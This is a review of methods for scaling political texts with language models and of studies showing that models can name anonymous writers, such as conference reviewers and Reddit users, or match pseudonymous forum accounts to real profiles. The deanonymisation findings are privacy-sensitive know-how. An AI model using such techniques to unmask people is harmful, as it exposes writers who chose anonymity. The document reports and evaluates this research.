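A researcher measuring how far a party moved to the right between two elections may need to score thousands of manifesto sentences. These texts are openly political, unlike the posts from which Lee and colleagues inferred private users' parties, so there is little doubt that they contain information about the party's position. The open questions are whether a language model measures that position accurately and whether someone who repeated the measurement would get the same result.

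### Text, author and target

Suppose a senator with one of the most left-wing voting records in the chamber writes this invented sentence:

> Senator Hale is wrong to block this tax cut for small shops.

The text's position on economic policy is somewhat right of centre, because it supports a tax cut, but its author's ideology is far to the left. The text's stance is against Hale and in favour of the tax cut. "Right", "left" and "against" are therefore correct answers to different questions. A model that recognises the senator and scores the sentence as left-wing has measured her reputation instead of the text.

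### Word counts before language models

Wordscores, which Laver, Benoit and Garry published in 2003, starts with reference texts whose positions the researcher knows. Each word's score is an average of those positions, weighted by how often each text uses the word. Suppose a left-wing manifesto at −1 uses "union" four times per 1,000 words, and a right-wing one at +1 uses it once. The score for "union" is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. A new text's score is the average of its words' scores. Words such as "the" appear equally often in both manifestos and score about 0, so text scores cluster near the middle and researchers usually rescale them.

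Wordfish, by Slapin and Proksch (2008), needs no reference texts. It treats the count of each word in each text as a draw from a Poisson distribution, as Mosteller and Wallace did with "upon", and models the expected count λ as

log λ = text effect + word effect + word weight × position

The text effect allows for the text's length, and the word effect allows for how common the word is. The word weight measures how strongly the word separates the two ends of the scale. The program estimates all of these together with the texts' positions. If "union" has a weight of −0.7, it should appear about four times (e^1.4) as often in a text at −1 as in an equally long text at +1. Nothing in the formula is specific to politics, so the scale is whatever best explains the differences in word counts, which might be topic or the year of writing.

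### Asking for a score and averaging

Instead of counting words, Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked a model to place each sentence of a document between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if the sentence had no relevant content. They sent each sentence separately and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. The document's position is the average of the numeric answers. For example, four sentences with the answers 20, 30, NA and 70 give a position of 40. Counting the NA as 50 would give 42.5, and doing this in a manifesto with many non-political sentences would pull the result strongly towards the centre.

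They tried this on 899 tweets by members of the US Congress, 18 British party manifestos, and 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages. They also placed each US senator by averaging the scores of 100 of the senator's tweets. The best models' scores had correlations above 0.90 with human coding or senators' votes. On single tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four human raters. Classifiers trained on about a million congressional tweets did worse, especially at telling members of the same party apart. Scoring the tweets with GPT-4 cost about $1.50, compared with £1,626 for the human raters.

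Splitting the text helped with manifestos, which the models scored less accurately in a single prompt. It made little difference for senators' tweets.

A model's scores can also cluster on a few values. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) asked models to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most of them a 1 or an 8. One remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If 6 has a probability of 0.5, 7 of 0.3 and 8 of 0.2, the score is 6.7 instead of 6. This worked better than using the model's stated score or comparing texts in pairs. Small models fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 human-labelled pairs could do as well or better. However, the paper measured negativity, fear about immigration and grandstanding, and the ranking of methods may differ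 for ideology. Weighting also changes little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as larger models tend to.

### Comparing politicians in pairs

People often find it easier to compare two things than to rate one. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, applied this to the 116th US Senate. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of two senators and asked which was more conservative, or more liberal, for all 5,151 possible pairs. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each senator a position z such that

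P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

where "beats" means that the model names i as the more conservative. The logarithm of the odds is then z_i − z_j. If A wins 80% of comparisons with B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If B leads C by the same amount, A should beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

The size of a gap can be estimated only if the results are mixed. If everyone in one group beat everyone in the other every time, the best-fitting gap between the groups would be infinite, and the data would show only which group was further right. Wu and colleagues' three complete runs gave almost identical scores, with correlations of at least 0.997. This is good for replication, but it also suggests that the distances come mainly from inconsistencies between different pairs rather than uncertainty about any one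 pair.

ChatGPT did not simply copy its scores from a published scale. It placed the Democrat Joe Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins, whereas the standard scores, which are based on senators' votes, place every Democrat to the left of every Republican. Wu and colleagues also built a gun control scale, which predicted votes on a gun law that Congress passed in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended.

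Pairwise comparison takes much more work as items are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats a study of European parties that needed 347,801 comparisons. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) scored US federal agencies by asking which of two "is perceived to be more liberal". That wording suits the method because a model that receives only names is summarising reputations, so its scores don't measure any particular text.

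### Scoring a whole list directly

In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to score every member of the 114th Senate in one answer, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right, so that each score could take account of the earlier ones. Because the order of the list might matter, they shuffled it and repeated the question many times. Some answers ran from −5 to 5 and others from −10 to 10, so they standardised each answer by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each senator's final score is the average of their standardised scores.

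They also scored 250 tweets by each senator. The results were more consistent when they first asked whether each tweet was ideological and scored only those that were. For Democrats, the average tweet score agreed closely with the score from the senator's name. For Republicans, the two agreed clearly only when GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. With this change, the correlation across both parties was 0.94. But GPT-3.5 produced both sets of scores, so the agreement could partly reflect a shared error.

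### Labelling stance

Stance detection labels a text's position on a particular target instead of placing the text on a scale. The 2016 SemEval competition set the usual format, in which a program receives a tweet and a target, such as Hillary Clinton, and answers "favour", "against" or "neither". The tweet need not mention the target, so praise for Donald Trump can count as opposition to Clinton.

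The usual score is the average of the F1 for "favour" and the F1 for "against". If 20 of 100 tweets are in favour, 50 against and 30 neither, a program that always answers "against" gets an F1 of 0.67 for that label and 0 for "favour", or 0.33 on average. The average excludes the F1 for "neither", but wrongly labelling a neutral tweet "favour" or "against" still lowers that label's precision.

Recent tests often give a language model an instruction but no examples. The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) defines stance, supplies the target and the text, and allows only the answers FAVOR or AGAINST, so a neutral text has no correct answer. *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic tweets, kept a "none" option and the usual F1 average. Its baselines included three large models that received no examples and smaller Arabic and multilingual models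 trained on labelled tweets.

A well-known comparison of GPT-4 with human coders tested how well it could infer an author's party, rather than the stance of a text. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg (2023) showed 500 tweets by US senators to GPT-4 and asked whether each author was a Democrat or a Republican. GPT-4 was more accurate than two political scientists and than the combined answers of ten crowd workers per tweet. It correctly attributed a Bible verse to a Republican, for example, although the verse takes no stance on any policy. The two experts did not specialise in US politics, and the tweets dated from autumn 2020, before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them with their authors' names. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2024), Törnberg extended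 the test to politicians from 11 countries, and GPT-4 again did best.

### Agreement with votes and experts

Researchers usually validate a scale by correlating it with an independent measure. For US politicians, the most common one is DW-NOMINATE, which places legislators so that those who vote alike are close together. For European parties, it is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country rate its parties.

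Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, had a panel of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) score 41 manifestos for the 2024 European Parliament election, sentence by sentence, on environmental protection and climate change. They checked the scores against the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, in which experts had rated 25 of the same parties. The table compares the results with those of the earlier studies.

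| Study | What the model received | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pairs of senators' names | Votes | 0.97 |
| O'Hagan and Schein | List of senators' names | Votes | 0.97 |
| O'Hagan and Schein | List of senators' names | Campaign donations | 0.94 |
| O'Hagan and Schein | List of senators' names | Word counts in speeches and tweets | 0.88 |
| Le Mens and Gallego | Tweets, manifestos and speeches | Votes, experts or crowd raters | Above 0.90 for the best models |
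| Corti and Siraj | Manifesto sentences with a party label | Expert survey | 0.82 (environment), 0.86 (climate); rank order only |

Knowing a senator's party is enough to produce a high correlation, so the Senate figures are less impressive than they look. Suppose two equally large parties have average scores 0.8 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each. A program that gave every Democrat −1 and every Republican +1 would correlate with these scores at 0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.15²), or about 0.94. Correlations within each party are more informative, and they show that the models' scores also carry information about individual senators. Wu and colleagues' were 0.84 for Democrats and 0.65 for Republicans, and O'Hagan and Schein's were 0.83 and 0.72 for the two parties.

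A model's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores and still be consistently too high or too low. On a scale from 0 to 5, Corti and Siraj's panel rated parties as greener than the experts did, by 0.74 points for the environment and 0.83 for climate. The panel would be useful for ranking the parties but misleading about how green any one of them is. Corti and Siraj think the main reason is that manifestos contain promises, while experts also consider what parties do. But given the same sentences, the three models had average errors of 0.48, 0.87 and 0.87 on the environment, so at least part of the difference comes from the models.

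All these comparisons concern the models' answers. Whether a model also has an internal direction for left and right is a separate question.

### Recognising the politician

A model that relies on a name or party label will score the same text differently when the label changes. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos. Four models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral, once without a party and once with each of four parties attached. Adding the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 14 percentage points, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name lowered it by 16.

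Human coders had shown the same bias in an earlier experiment, but only for those two parties, whereas the models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right parties. In the analysis most similar to the human study's analysis, the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 46 points for the models and 22 for the human coders. The choice of statistical method changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

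A party label can be useful evidence of what the author wants. One statement called for a "modern and objective immigration policy", which probably means different things coming from the Greens and the Freedom Party. But using the label introduces error if the researcher wants to measure the text alone.

A more recent experiment shows that the problem remains, at least in a small model. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20b 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders, showing each post without an author and under each leader's name. The model simulated members of the public and marked each post as "support", "neutral" or "reject", scored as 1, 0 and −1. Naming the far-right leader Santiago Abascal lowered the average score by 0.19, and naming either of the others lowered it by 0.10. The experiment measured simulated readers' reactions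 rather than ideology, but the text of each post was identical each time.

The obvious remedy is to mask the names, as Yeste and colleagues did by replacing leaders' names, parties, campaign hashtags and user handles with placeholders. Using invented names instead would introduce new associations. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), most of the fictional names that received positive labels were female, and most of those that received negative labels were non-Western.

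Masking also has limits. Even with placeholders, a post that speaks for the government can only be by Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister. A keyword search for such clues found that 46% of the posts were implausible when attributed to at least one of the three names, and it missed many others. Corti and Siraj left the text unmasked, put the party's name above each batch of sentences and told the models to ignore it. Since the expert survey also reflects a party's reputation, a model that used the party's name would have looked more accurate. Repeating the test without party names would show how much they helped.

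Masking does not prevent contamination, so researchers also need texts that the model did not see in training. Le Mens and Gallego chose tweets published after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. But their paper also reports results for GPT-4o, whose training data runs to October 2023 and may have included those tweets. O'Hagan and Schein wrote their own examples. In one, a student mentions a new community garden at dinner. His father mutters "these people" and, when asked what he means, says that he goes to work every day and this is what he sees. GPT-4's scores for 24 versions of the scene closely matched the researchers' impressions. The model could not have memorized examples written for the study, but the researchers who wrote them also decided the right answers.

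### Prompt wording and the model's own lean

Choosing a different model or slightly changing the instructions can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with at least five prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

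With the best models, 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Choosing "no difference" half the time and a random direction otherwise would be wrong about 62% of the time on the same measure. The error rate was above 65% in some set-ups for classifying ideology and the framing of an issue. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

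A dishonest researcher could do much worse by choosing the model and prompt that give a desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the model and prompt before seeing the results, then reporting how much the answer varies across reasonable alternatives. Searching for a better prompt is less useful, since prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors in Baumann and colleagues' analysis.

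A model with a political lean makes errors that mostly go in one direction. GPT-4 guessed "Democrat" too often in Törnberg's balanced sample, though so did the human coders. Models may also be less familiar with some parties' language. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) found that models predict sentences from manifestos and parliamentary debates less well for some parties than for others. That could make scores for those parties less accurate, but poor prediction does not by itself show a bias to the left or right.

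Using several models helps reveal one model's peculiarities, but it cannot remove a bias they share. In Corti and Siraj's panel, the three models' environmental scores for a party typically differed by about 0.3 points, yet their average was 0.8 points from the experts' rating. Parties on which the models disagreed more tended to have larger errors, with correlations of 0.36 for the environment and 0.43 for climate. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o treated only 4% of sentences as relevant, compared with 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini, so its averages for some parties were based on very few sentences.

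### Less familiar countries

The United States and Britain are easy cases because a model's training data contains so much writing about their politicians. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models on eight parties in Japan and South Korea, giving them only the party names. They scored the models against data from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record what share of each manifesto concerns each issue, which measures how much a party emphasizes an issue, not whether it supports or opposes it.

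In Attia and Chudziak's tests, the models correctly picked which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. They correctly placed a single party on a four-level scale of emphasis only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always choosing the lowest level. The models could compare parties to some extent but couldn't judge how much emphasis each one put on an issue. Accuracy on the second task rose to 96% when the prompt included the correct levels, so the models could use the scale when given that information.

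The test included no Western country for comparison, so part of the weakness may come from the task itself. The test may also understate the problem, because Attia and Chudziak left out smaller parties after a pilot showed that the models knew little about them.

Claude Sonnet responded that it did not know in 54% of cases, while Gemini Flash always gave an answer. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which covers regions with little data, instructs models to give a best estimate even for an unfamiliar politician and to mark it as low confidence. Researchers who use such estimates need to check that the low-confidence ones have larger errors. Where a manifesto or speech exists, giving the model the text is safer than relying on its memory. Even then, accuracy can vary by language, as Le Mens and Gallego warn, and researchers could mistake that variation for a political difference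 between countries.

### When the model changes

A company can update a model without changing its name, so a researcher who repeats the same prompt may get different scores. Corti and Siraj therefore used dated versions where available and archived the raw answers. They also set the temperature to 0, although hosted models can still vary at that setting. The Claude Sonnet model in Attia and Chudziak's test no longer accepted the setting. Le Mens and Gallego recommend open models when they are accurate enough, because anyone can keep a copy.

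A fixed model's knowledge goes out of date. Yeste and colleagues' simulated voters ranked three leaders in the same order as every Spanish opinion survey up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. From 2025, the match became weaker among right-wing respondents. Repeating the study with the same model would reproduce the original scores, including any that are now wrong.

### Correcting later statistics with a hand-coded sample

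Researchers usually use the labels to compare parties or years, so errors in the labels carry over into those comparisons. Suppose a model labels 60% of party A's posts and 50% of party B's as opposing a policy. Human coders then label a random 200 posts from each party and find that the model overstated party A's opposition by 10 percentage points, while its errors for party B cancelled out. After correction, both parties are at 50%.

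A method called *design-based supervised learning* applies this correction to each text. Most texts keep the model's label. For a hand-coded text, the value is

model label + (human label − model label) / probability of selection

with "against" counted as 1 and anything else as 0. If coders labelled 200 of 10,000 posts, the probability is 0.02 and each error they found counts fifty times, standing in for similar errors in the posts they did not label. This works only if the researcher knows each text's chance of selection. A sample of posts that happened to be easy to code would not do.

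The correction adds uncertainty. If the model and the coders disagree on a fifth of the posts in the example, the corrected difference between the parties has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a real difference of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind brought false positives down to the intended level but increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

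Another test used only human labels. With just 100 of them, false positives occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when human and model labels were combined without correction. But small human samples miss real differences, and even 1,000 human labels left an overall error rate of about 20%.

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so errors are probably more common in ordinary projects. The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If the coders can see party names, their labels may contain the same bias as the model's, and the correction will not remove it.

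## Testing whether a model can name the writer

Author identification tests whether a model can recognise the writer, whereas recognising the politician spoils the measurement when researchers use a model to score political texts. A model can arrive at a name in two ways, and each needs a different kind of test.

A model can name a writer in two ways. In recognition, it identifies someone from a text it has never seen because it learned during training how that person writes and what they write about. In matching, it collects facts from someone's posts, such as a job, a town and a hobby, and looks elsewhere for a person who fits them. A famous novelist may be recognisable from a paragraph that contains no facts about her. A nurse who has never published anything under her own name is hard to recognise, but a search may find her if her posts mention her ward, her running club and the year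 she moved to Hull.

### One text and no list of candidates

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 named her from text she had never published, some of which she wrote in high school. Stories like this are poor evidence about writers in general, because they come from people who have published a lot, and people the model fails to name have little reason to write about it.

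In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a systematic test in which they gave a model one text at a time and asked who had written it. The model had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. The researchers also withheld details of their own accounts from the models, after a coding tool in an early run quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written.

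The paper's largest collection was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Researchers write such reviews anonymously to help a conference decide which papers to accept. Nobody had made these reviewers' names public, so a model could not have memorised who wrote which review. One of the paper's authors, Hal Daumé III, had been a programme co-chair of the conference and had ethics approval to study the reviews. He ran this part of the test alone and reported only totals, which protects the reviewers but prevents outsiders from checking the result.

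Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, for 5.4%. The scoring allowed abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and with exact matching Fable's score was 50.1%. Even with the list of reviewers, a random guess would be right only 0.03% of the time.

The other texts were 398 private reviews that six researchers volunteered and four sets of public texts that appeared online after Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 2026. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person, or the right username on Reddit.

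| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Research papers (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Short stories and novel excerpts (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
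| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The rows differ in difficulty. For papers, naming any one co-author counted as correct. About half of the public reviews were probably written by AI, according to the detection tool Pangram, and the models named the reviewer for only 1 to 4% of those. Excluding these reviews raises Fable's score on public reviews to 39.3%. Refusals were too rare to make much difference.

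The Reddit figure also depends on the choice of comments. Desai and colleagues wanted long comments, so they asked Claude to suggest suitable forums and kept only comments of at least 200 words. Most of the 32 forums are about programming, science or other academic subjects. Fable named the writers of 79% of the comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Very active users were easier to name and supplied more of the comments. If every user counts equally, Fable's accuracy falls from 31% to 24%. It named 26% of the users at least once.

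### Confidence and length

The models gave a confidence level with each answer, and for the Claude models it was informative. On the public texts, Fable's average confidence was 17% and its accuracy was 27%, so it was underconfident. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right.

Accepting only those answers would give a precision of 87% and a recall of about 22% (0.25 × 0.87), while accepting every answer would give 27% for both. The stricter rule loses about a fifth of the right answers but removes about 95% of the wrong ones, so an accuracy of 27% is a greater threat to anonymity than it sounds. Only 0.3% of Fable's answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

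DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, but only 5% of its answers were right. A tester therefore has to check, for each model, whether its confidence indicates accuracy.

When the researchers repeated the Reddit test with Fable five times, its overall score stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. Fable was right all five times for 25% of the comments and wrong all five times for 63%, so another attempt would not correct most of its errors.

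Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable identified who wrote 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 stories over 4,000. The groups are small, and better-known authors may also have written more of the longer stories. Content matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter passages of her own writing to see how much it needed to identify her. It needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, but as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, even though she had removed some of the most specific details.

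### Topic, citations and style

A model might name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the subject. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language processing that Pangram had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who work on the problem. They then gave it the full text and asked who had written the paper.

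| What Opus 5.5 received | Named a co-author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

These percentages correspond to 4, 18 and 26 of the 34 papers, so Opus could often name an author without seeing the body of the paper. This isn't purely knowledge of the topic, since the authors wrote the abstract themselves and it describes their particular contribution. The full text improved the results further, but not purely through style, because it also cites earlier work, sometimes by the same authors.

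For reviews, the topic was much less useful for identifying the writer. When Opus saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, it named the reviewer for 2.0% of the public reviews that Pangram had not labelled as AI-written, compared with 28.4% when it saw the review itself. Many people could have reviewed any given paper, so Opus must have used something in what the reviewer wrote. The researchers could not run this control on the ICML reviews without changing their ethics approval.

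Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own papers. Of the 1,559 public reviews, 106 contained such self-citations, and Fable named the reviewer for 80% of those, compared with 17% of the rest. Those 106 reviews are 7% of the total and account for about a quarter of Fable's right answers, so most of its right answers did not depend on self-citation. Nobody has counted self-citations in the ICML reviews, where they may be more common.

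The models' explanations suggest that content was more useful than form. On a sample of 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable was right more often when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the review's structure (a correlation of −0.36). These explanations are weak evidence, though, because a model may describe the layout simply because it found no useful clue. Style also seems to help, since accuracy fell when another model rewrote the texts to disguise it. But the models could use everything in a text, so these tests don't show how well a model could recognise a writer from style alone.

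### Writers the model already knows

In a separate test, Desai and colleagues gave the models only a person's name or username, asked them to rate their familiarity with it from 0 to 3, and averaged two ratings for each name. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the writer for 58 to 61% of texts by people they rated 3, but 1 to 4% of texts by people they rated 0. On the ICML reviews, Fable's accuracy was 76% for reviewers it rated 3 and 0% for those it rated 0.

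This rating predicted success better than any outside measure the researchers tried. On Reddit, its AUC for separating the accounts Opus could identify from those it could not was 0.89 (random guessing scores 0.5), compared with 0.78 for how much the account had posted. The amount posted was still a good predictor. Fable was right for 2% of comments by users who had posted nothing in the same forum during a recent 12-month period, 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts or comments, and 69% for users with more than 500. For fiction, Fable named the writer of all 34 stories by people with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by people with no profile there.

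Exposure during training seems to matter more than eminence, so the familiarity rating may not simply measure how eminent someone is. Among ICML reviewers, how often Fable recognised a person's reviews had a correlation of 0.31 with the number of times their name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in an open collection of training text. The correlation was only 0.13 with the number of papers they had published and 0.11 with their number of citations. Outsiders can't test the effect of exposure directly because the companies do not publish their training data.

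A model can still identify a writer it has given a low rating. On Reddit, 70 of Argon's 126 right answers were for accounts it had rated below 1.5. The case in *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) is less clear. Stevens, who calls himself a very minor internet personality, reports that Claude reliably named him from his writing, although it claimed to know nothing about him. He had hidden his name before asking what Claude knew about him, so its reply does not show how it would have rated his name.

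Extra reasoning helped most with writers who were slightly familiar to the model. The researchers tested 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. For accounts that Fable rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8.4% at the lowest setting to 44.2% at the highest, though there were only 19 such accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Accuracy for very familiar accounts was about 90% at every setting. For unfamiliar accounts, it stayed at 0% until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve a weak memory, as it does with obscure facts, but it cannot supply a name that the model never learned to connect with a writing style.

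A model can infer a stranger's attributes, for example that they are probably a British hospital worker, because it has learned what such people tend to write. To name the stranger from the text alone, it needs to have learned about that individual.

Texts by AI models show a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models which one had written each text. Fable named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 35% of those from the other eight companies, whose models are less widely used. It named the exact model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

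High recall can hide low precision in this task. Fable recognised 99% of the Claude texts as Anthropic's, but when it answered "Anthropic" it was right only 51% of the time. It also answered "Anthropic" for texts by several other companies' models, including nearly all of those by two recent Chinese models, which may have been trained on Claude's output.

### What the model has stored about a person

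The texts in these tests were private or new, so the models could not have recalled them word for word. To name the writers, they must have learned a more general link between a name and certain subjects, opinions or turns of phrase. This resembles a persona, except that it describes one person instead of a cluster of people. A test is contaminated if the model was trained on the test text, but not if it was trained on the writer's other work, which it needs to recognize the writer.

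A model that has stored such a link might also be able to use it in reverse, to write like the person. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a username and a forum, but no sample of the person's writing, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They did this for 565 accounts, then asked Opus who had written each imitation.

| Accounts | Opus named the target from at least one imitation |
|---|---|
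| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 74 of 166 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Neither | 0 of 149 |

Opus did not always succeed when it claimed to be familiar with a username. It mostly succeeded with people whose real comments it could also recognise, which suggests that both abilities draw on the same stored information.

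Opus both wrote and judged the imitations, so an imitation could succeed by mentioning a project that Opus associates with the username, without sounding anything like the person. Human readers who know the user's comments would be better judges. The test also provides little evidence about what happens inside the model, or about whether this stored information affects its answers when nobody has asked it to name or imitate anyone.

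### Matching a profile to a person

Even if no model has learned about a person, the facts in their posts can still identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, and mostly abstained in the rest. Its recall was 67% and its precision was 90%.

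The agent's result doesn't separate the language model's contribution from the search engine's. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran tests without web access, in which a system built from language models had to find a person's match in a fixed set of accounts. In the first, it received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It could abstain, and they adjusted how confident it had to be before answering. When the threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts.

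An older method found 0.1%. Narayanan and Shmatikov developed it in 2008 to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles. It looks for overlaps between two records and gives more weight to rare ones, since sharing an obscure film is stronger evidence of a match than sharing a popular one. For the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues replaced the films with 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

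This comparison may overstate the language models' advantage, because they worked from free-text summaries while the older method had only a fixed list of attributes. A second test was more even, because both methods used the same film titles, estimated ratings and dates, which a language model had extracted from Reddit posts. The task was to match 9,781 people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in smaller ones. At 99% precision, the language models found only 2.8% of the matches, and the older method found none. Neither test included a method that used word counts from the full text, which would be a useful simple baseline.

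The film test also shows that people become easier to identify as they disclose more small details. At 90% precision, the language models found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Why edited profiles are easier than real pseudonyms

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so they probably mention their employer or city more freely than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Removing names and links afterwards does not correct for this difference, and the researchers deliberately left in facts such as institutions, interests and the names of colleagues.

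Among other groups, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit (72% precision) and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers there (90% precision). Many people in the second group had written about software jobs in general terms, without naming employers or projects.

The closest thing to a test on real anonymous people used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent examined the 33 who had talked about their past research and proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right, but they had no answer key, so they compared each interview with the named scientist's public record. Scientists are also easier to find than most people because they publish descriptions of their work.

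A third kind of test does not rely on people who reveal their identity. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, left out a year in between, and used language models to try to match the two. At 90% precision, the models found 67.3% of 5,000 matches among 10,000 candidates. But both parts of each history came from the same account, and a person who opens a second account to keep something private may write about different things there.

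Identifying the writer also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a million candidates and estimated recall of about 45%, although nobody has tested a pool that large.

Recognition may also have helped in these matching tests, since the models had probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit. Lermen and colleagues take the improvement from more reasoning as some evidence that memory is not the only explanation. Desai and colleagues later found that reasoning also helped models name writers who were only slightly familiar to them, which weakens that argument. A better control would be to have the model rate its familiarity with each person and to report the results separately for unfamiliar people.

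### When few profiles have a match

In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account among the candidates. In practice, many of the people someone looks for will not be among the candidates, and any match the method gives for them will be wrong. This lowers precision even if the method works as well as before.

Take the result of 68% recall at 90% precision. If all of 10,000 profiles have a match, the method gives 6,800 right answers. At 90% precision, these are nine tenths of all its answers, so it also gives about 756 wrong ones. Now suppose that fewer profiles have a match but the method still answers wrongly for 7.56% of all profiles:

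| Profiles with a match | Right answers | Wrong answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 6,800 | 756 | 90% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 680 | 756 | 47% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 68 | 756 | 8% |

If one profile in ten has a match, more than half of the names are wrong, and if only one in a hundred has a match, more than 90% are wrong. Recall stays at 68% in both cases because it is calculated only on the profiles that have a match.

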